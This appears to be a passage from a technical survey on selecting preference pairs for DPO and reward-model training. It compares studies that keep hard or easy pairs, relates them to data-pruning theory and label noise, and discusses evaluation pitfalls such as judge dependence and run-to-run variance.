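The most direct check is to ask more people to label the same pair. Suppose that a new annotator would support the surprising label 10% of the time if it is a mistake, 20% if it reflects a minority view, and 90% if the model has a gap. The table gives the probability of each result from four new labels.

| New labels supporting the original | Mistake | Minority view | Gap in the model |
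|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Four labels are usually enough to identify a gap in the model, but they are much less reliable for telling a mistake from a minority view. If a mistake and a minority view were equally likely beforehand, four labels that disagree with the original would raise the probability of a mistake only to 0.62. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating a 20% share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 62 labels.

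Developers can settle this more cheaply by recording who gave each label, which lets them compare one person's labels across different pairs. If mistakes are random and occur 10% of the time, the chance that someone mistakenly picks the shorter response in at least nine of ten pairs is about one in 100 million, so such a pattern almost certainly has another cause. That cause could still be a misunderstanding of the instructions or a deliberate attempt to corrupt the data, so a developer would have to ask the annotator or check the guidelines. The method also needs many labels from each person, and the inconsistency found in PRISM means that even a sincere preference may be hard to detect.

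A stronger model's judgment is the easiest evidence to collect, and it's most useful when an answer can be checked. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares the labels in several public datasets with the scores of an independent reward model. The labels and scores conflicted less often for code pairs than for general ones. The paper suggests this is because missing features and syntax errors are easy to recognize. For a mathematical proof or a program, a developer can go further and run a checker or a test.

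Model verdicts are much less reliable on matters of taste. In the *TaP* comparison, language models agreed with one another over 90% of the time, more often than people did, so agreement among models doesn't show that people would agree. Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators were split over whether to answer a request or refuse, the judge favoured answering in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%. A developer who treated its verdicts as correct would mark many sincere preferences for refusal as mistakes.

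## Why studies of hard pairs reach opposite results

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao and colleagues improved DPO by removing the hardest half of the pairs. Qi and colleagues kept only the hardest tenth and did better than with a random sample. Different definitions of "hard" explain less of this conflict than one might expect, because both groups rank pairs by nearly the same quantity. Gao and colleagues use validation loss, which is high when the DPO margin is low, and Qi and colleagues use the implicit reward gap, which is that same margin. If both groups had used the same scoring model, they would have kept almost entirely different pairs.

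| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | DPO loss on pairs left out of training, averaged over three models | DPO margin under one fixed model |
| Model that measures it | Six copies of the model to be trained, each trained on half of the dataset | A separate Llama 3 model that has already had preference training |
| Share kept | Easiest 50% | Hardest 10% |
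| Model trained | Four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with DPO | Gemma 2 2B as a reward model; Tulu 3 8B with DPO |
| Data | UltraFeedback | SHP, Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow |
| Evaluation | AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4 models | *RewardBench* accuracy; AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o |
| Random subset of equal size | No | Yes |

### Hard for which model

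Gao and colleagues train their scoring models on half of a dataset before scoring the other half. Qi and colleagues used a selector that had finished its preference training before it scored any of the four datasets. A pair can therefore be easy by the first method and hard by the second. Suppose the annotators of a dataset liked answers that end with a follow-up question. A model trained on half of that dataset would learn this preference and predict it in the other half, but a selector trained on other data might not predict it. The new model would learn something from these pairs, and learn it easily, so both groups could be right to keep them.

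The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that a 3-billion-parameter model had sorted by difficulty. This helped, but somewhat less than using the larger model's own ranking, so it matters which model measures difficulty. But they also found that four different models learned pairs in much the same order, and Qi and colleagues got similar results from three different selectors. Qi and colleagues conclude that models largely agree on which pairs are difficult, but they compared only the final benchmark scores, and quite different selections can lead to similar scores.

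A direct check would take little work, because both groups used UltraFeedback and Gao and colleagues have released their validation losses. It would involve scoring the dataset with the other selector and counting how many of the pairs that selector ranks in the hardest tenth fall in the half that Selective DPO discards. If nearly all of them do, the choice of selector can't explain the conflict.

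### The baseline called SDPO

Qi and colleagues appear to have compared the two approaches, since they cite Gao and colleagues for a baseline called SDPO. But they describe it as favouring pairs with a large policy margin and low reward model uncertainty. The large margin fits Selective DPO, where it means a low validation loss, but Selective DPO doesn't use a reward model's uncertainty. Qi and colleagues may have described the method loosely or run a different one, and their account isn't detailed enough to tell which.

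Even if the baseline is Selective DPO, the comparison used an unsuitable setting for it. Every selection method kept 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half and report that keeping too few pairs restricts training to the simplest examples and lowers performance. The baseline's worse result is therefore weak evidence against keeping the easiest half.

### A tenth and a half

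Gao and colleagues' method keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs (about 30,500), while Qi and colleagues' method keeps the hardest tenth (about 6,100). Neither group trained on the other's subset alone, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

Training on the smaller share can also do less harm, because with the same batch size and number of passes, a tenth of the data means a tenth of the updates. Choosing the pairs carefully may also make little difference to the result. Before DPO, the Tulu 3 model that Qi and colleagues started from had a length-controlled win rate of 2.6%. A random tenth of UltraFeedback raised this to 17.5%, and the full dataset raised it to 18.4%, so the random tenth gave 94% of the full dataset's improvement.

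One of their reward model runs used the same share of pairs as Selective DPO, but took the hardest half instead of the easiest. Training on that half of SHP gave a *RewardBench* total of 69.9, compared with 70.1 for all the pairs, so dropping the easy half made little difference in this run. A proper comparison would also have needed runs on the easiest half and a random half of SHP.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score is generally unsuited to keeping 30% of a dataset or less, because most such methods then do worse than random selection. Qi and colleagues still beat random selection when they kept a tenth of the data, but their results collapsed when they kept only 5% of SHP.

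### Why the best examples depend on how many there are

In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues worked out when a learner should keep hard examples and when it should keep easy ones. They studied a perceptron, a classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron is trained to recover the teacher's weights from those labels. A reward model with fixed features has the same form if its input is the difference between two responses' features and the labels never contradict the true scores.

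An example's margin is how far it lies from the teacher's decision boundary, on the side its label indicates, so hard examples have small margins. In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, which examples are best to keep depends on α, the ratio of examples to parameters. When α is large, keeping the hardest examples gives a much lower error than keeping a random subset of the same size. When α is small, keeping the hardest is worse than random, and keeping the easiest is best.

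A learner that averages its examples shows why hard examples fail when data are scarce. Each input has a part that points in the teacher's direction, equal in size to the margin, and a much longer part that points in a random direction. Averaging P examples with N features shrinks the random part to a length of about √(N/P) and leaves the part in the teacher's direction unchanged. With as many examples as features, the random part has length 1. A student trained on examples with a margin of 2 is then 27 degrees away from the teacher and wrong on 15% of new inputs. If the margin is 0.1, the student is 84 degrees away and wrong on 47%, which is hardly better than guessing.

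When data is plentiful, each hard example helps a student that fits every label by restricting where the boundary can run, because the boundary has to pass on the correct side of a point very close to it. An easy example adds no new restriction once the student has the rough direction right. Sorscher and colleagues describe easy examples as coarse-grained information about the target and hard ones as fine-grained. When they trained an image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the amount of data determined whether easy or hard examples were better to keep, as the theory predicts.

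The theory also implies a limit on how much data a developer can usefully discard. Nobody knows the teacher, so an imperfect "probe" model must rank the examples. If the probe's weights are 10 degrees away from the teacher's, it misclassifies 5.6% of inputs, and with very large datasets, keeping fewer than 24% of the examples does not reduce error further. At 20 degrees, the probe misclassifies 11% and the limit is 46%. Reward models contradict far more than 11% of real labels, although many of those labels may be wrong. If these limits applied to preferences, keeping only a tenth of the examples would usually discard too many.

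### When the labels are unreliable

The teacher in this theory labels every example correctly. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) instead generate the labels from a second set of weights that differs from the true one, so some labels can be wrong. They prove that, with plentiful data and an excellent model to rank the examples, keeping the hardest examples is best if the labels are also excellent, and keeping the easiest is best if the labels are poor.

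The results reverse because the hardest examples lie near the true boundary, where labels are most often wrong. If the labeller's boundary is tilted 18 degrees from the true one, 10% of all labels are wrong, and nearly all of those are close to the true boundary. The error rate falls from 38% at a distance of 0.1 standard deviations of the inputs to 0.1% at 1 standard deviation. A developer who keeps the hardest examples would therefore collect most of the errors.

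In simulations, Dohmatob and colleagues compared keeping hard examples with keeping random ones, varying the share kept from a small fraction to the whole dataset. Training on everything worked best when data were scarce or the labels were poor. Keeping a small set of hard examples worked best only when data were plentiful and the labels were accurate.

Dohmatob and colleagues use the same theory to explain conflicting results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A language model trained on 1,000 selected solutions answered 56.7% of the 2024 problems correctly, compared with 53.3% for one trained on the full set of 59,000. In another study, scores on the hardest AIME problems rose from 28.4% with 1,000 training examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the starting model was strong on typical problems and weak on the hardest ones, so the best selection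 of training examples depended on which problems the test contained. Their explanation fits these results, but it hasn't been tested in a controlled way here because the results come from several teams using different data.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) claims to prove which rule is best when data is scarce and which is best when it is plentiful, among rules that either keep or drop each example. According to the paper, the best rule for plentiful data is a slightly modified version of keeping the hardest examples.

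### How well the theory fits preference data

A direct test of the theory would train models on hard, easy and random subsets of the same preference data at several dataset sizes. None of the preference studies discussed here did this, but some of their results are relevant to the theory.

Pang and colleagues found that easy pairs worked better than hard ones in small subsets, which fits the theory for scarce data. But their hard pairs had close ratings, so unreliable labels on near-ties would produce the same pattern. In the theory, easy examples also work better when data is plentiful but labels are poor.

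The theory predicts that hard examples have a bigger advantage over random ones when the original dataset is larger. Qi and colleagues used datasets of different sizes, which allows a rough check of this prediction. The table sorts their reward model results by dataset size.

| Dataset | Pairs before selection | Lead of the hardest tenth over a random tenth |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 3.1 points |
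| Skywork | 77,000 | 4.0 points |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 1.3 points |
| SHP | 385,000 | 1.7 points |

The lead was smaller on the two larger datasets, which is the opposite of what the theory predicted. But the datasets also differ in where their prompts and labels come from, so this is only weak evidence against the theory. For example, poor labels could reduce the lead on SHP.

Gao and colleagues' result on model size is harder to reconcile with the perceptron theory. A larger model has more parameters for the same number of pairs, which lowers α and should favour easy pairs, but they found that larger models could use a bigger share of the difficult ones. The theory cannot represent their explanation, that a model can be too small for the task, because the student always has the same number of weights as the teacher. Counting parameters is also a poor guide to how much data a pretrained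 model needs. Sorscher and colleagues found that an image model pretrained on a large dataset could learn CIFAR-10 as well from 10% of the examples as from all of them. The same 7,000 pairs may therefore be plenty for a larger language model but too few for a smaller one.

The hard examples in the theory are also different, because they are close calls with correct labels. Qi and colleagues' rule starts with the pairs whose labels the selector contradicts most strongly, while Gao and colleagues' rule discards those pairs first. When data is plentiful, the theory favors keeping close calls and leaving out strongly contradicted pairs, but neither group tested that strategy.

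One finding from images probably does apply to preference data. Every ranking method that Sorscher and colleagues tried on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, left some types of object underrepresented. This lowered accuracy until they partly rebalanced the selection. In both preference studies, performance on mathematics or reasoning fell after selection, and neither study balanced its selection by subject. Some of the apparent effect of difficulty may therefore come from losing one kind of prompt.

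### Accurate reward models and good policies

A weighting can improve a reward model's accuracy and harm the final language model, or the reverse.

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. The language model writes A or B 98% of the time. One reward model ranks them B, A, C, D and gets five of the six pairs right. Another ranks them A, D, C, B and gets only three right. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards B with the first reward model and towards A with the second. The less accurate reward model trains the better language model because its mistakes all involve C or D, which the language model rarely writes. A weighting that fixes many comparisons like C against D would raise benchmark accuracy without improving the trained language model.

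The size of the margin between two scores also affects reinforcement learning, but accuracy doesn't measure it. If a language model writes two responses equally often and their scores differ by g, the gradient of its average score with respect to the log odds between them is g/4. A margin of 2 therefore gives a gradient twenty times as large as a margin of 0.1, although both count as one correct ranking. Training that gives surprising pairs extra weight mostly stops widening a margin once the ranking is right, while training that discounts them keeps widening it. So a reward model trained with the discount could score lower on *RewardBench* and still produce faster reinforcement learning at a given learning rate and KL penalty.

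In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on the tenth of the data they selected as hardest usually gave a worse reward model but a better DPO model than training on all the data. The tenth selected by the SDPO baseline gave better reward models than a random tenth on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. But its DPO models tied with those trained on a random tenth on one dataset and did worse on the other three, by up to 2.1 points with length control. Researchers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about SDPO's selection depending on whether they tested only reward models or only DPO models.

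These results count against one way of reconciling the two studies, which is that hard pairs are harmful mainly because DPO lowers the probability of both responses. If that were true, then relative to the full data, the hardest tenth should have looked worse in DPO than in reward model training, but it looked better. The results don't show that accurate reward models train worse policies, because the reward models and the DPO models were trained separately from different starting points, and nobody used the reward models to train a language model.

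Gao and colleagues focused on language models, but they also report that Selective DPO's implicit reward was more accurate on test pairs and gave wider margins than ordinary DPO's. In their setting, the two measures agreed.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment on the scores developers use to build pairs. DPO trains only on the preferred and rejected responses, so a score that identifies the best responses well may still produce poor training pairs. The experiment used the same starting model, training recipe and number of pairs (4,000) for each scoring rule. Pairs built with a strict pass-or-fail gate gave a policy that scored 0.758 on a test using 16 sampled answers, while pairs built from a simple sum of scores gave one that scored 0.596. A third rule, which gave one component a weight of 0.1, led to a score of 0.770, even though it shared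 only 15% of its pairs with the gate. Similar benchmark results from different selectors therefore don't prove that the selectors chose similar pairs.

### Weaknesses that the experiments share

Most of the studies train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many rely on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. A weighting rule that works on this dataset may be exploiting biases in GPT-4's ratings. Another GPT-4 model usually does the final evaluation, and it may share those biases.

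Changing the judge can reverse a result. In the Selective DPO comparison, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SimPO beat ordinary DPO on Llama 3 8B by 3.8 points with length control. When Pang and colleagues evaluated published DPO and SimPO models with GPT-4.1, DPO scored 9.4% and SimPO 6.8%. Different settings for generating the answers may also have contributed.

Random variation is often as large as the reported gains. On AlpacaEval, a win rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points if each comparison counts as a win or a loss. Qi and colleagues' DPO models beat random selection in all four tests, by 0.9 to 1.3 points with length control. Any one of those leads could be chance. The four together are better evidence, but if the method made no difference, four independent tests would still all favour it one time in 16. Training with several seeds would give a clearer answer, but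 most of the headline tables contain a single run for each method.

Training settings can matter as much as the choice of pairs. Gao and colleagues ran Selective DPO on Llama 3 8B with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and needs a different learning rate. The raw win rate was 7 points lower with LoRA on the same selected data. They tried five learning rates for full fine-tuning but took the DPO baseline's score from another source, so a developer can't tell how much of Selective DPO's gain over DPO would remain if both were tuned equally.

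### Comparisons from 2026

Pang and colleagues came closest to an independent check of Selective DPO. They trained with the released difficulty scores and compared the results with ordinary DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The figures are AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

| Starting model and data | DPO, length-controlled | Selective DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
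| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 30.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Argilla | 2.9 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO's data | 19.5 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 1.1 |

On Llama 3 with UltraFeedback, the raw win rate nearly doubled while the length-controlled rate fell slightly, so the extra wins probably came from longer answers. With length control, Selective DPO beat DPO in two of the five settings, by less than a point each time. The last row looks like a failed training run and probably shows little about easy pairs. Pang and colleagues were also testing a rival method of their own, and they used the same kind of models and main dataset as earlier studies. Still, the large advantage that Gao and colleagues reported did not reappear when Pang and colleagues ran the comparison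 with a different judge.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) does more to control for chance and for dependence on one judge. It compares active selection with random selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes new responses and a judge labels them during training. It tests several language models, datasets, judges and random seeds, reports variance as well as averages, and finds that random selection is hard to beat. However, online selection chooses which new pairs to label, and no one has yet compared the easiest half and the hardest tenth of an already labeled dataset as carefully.
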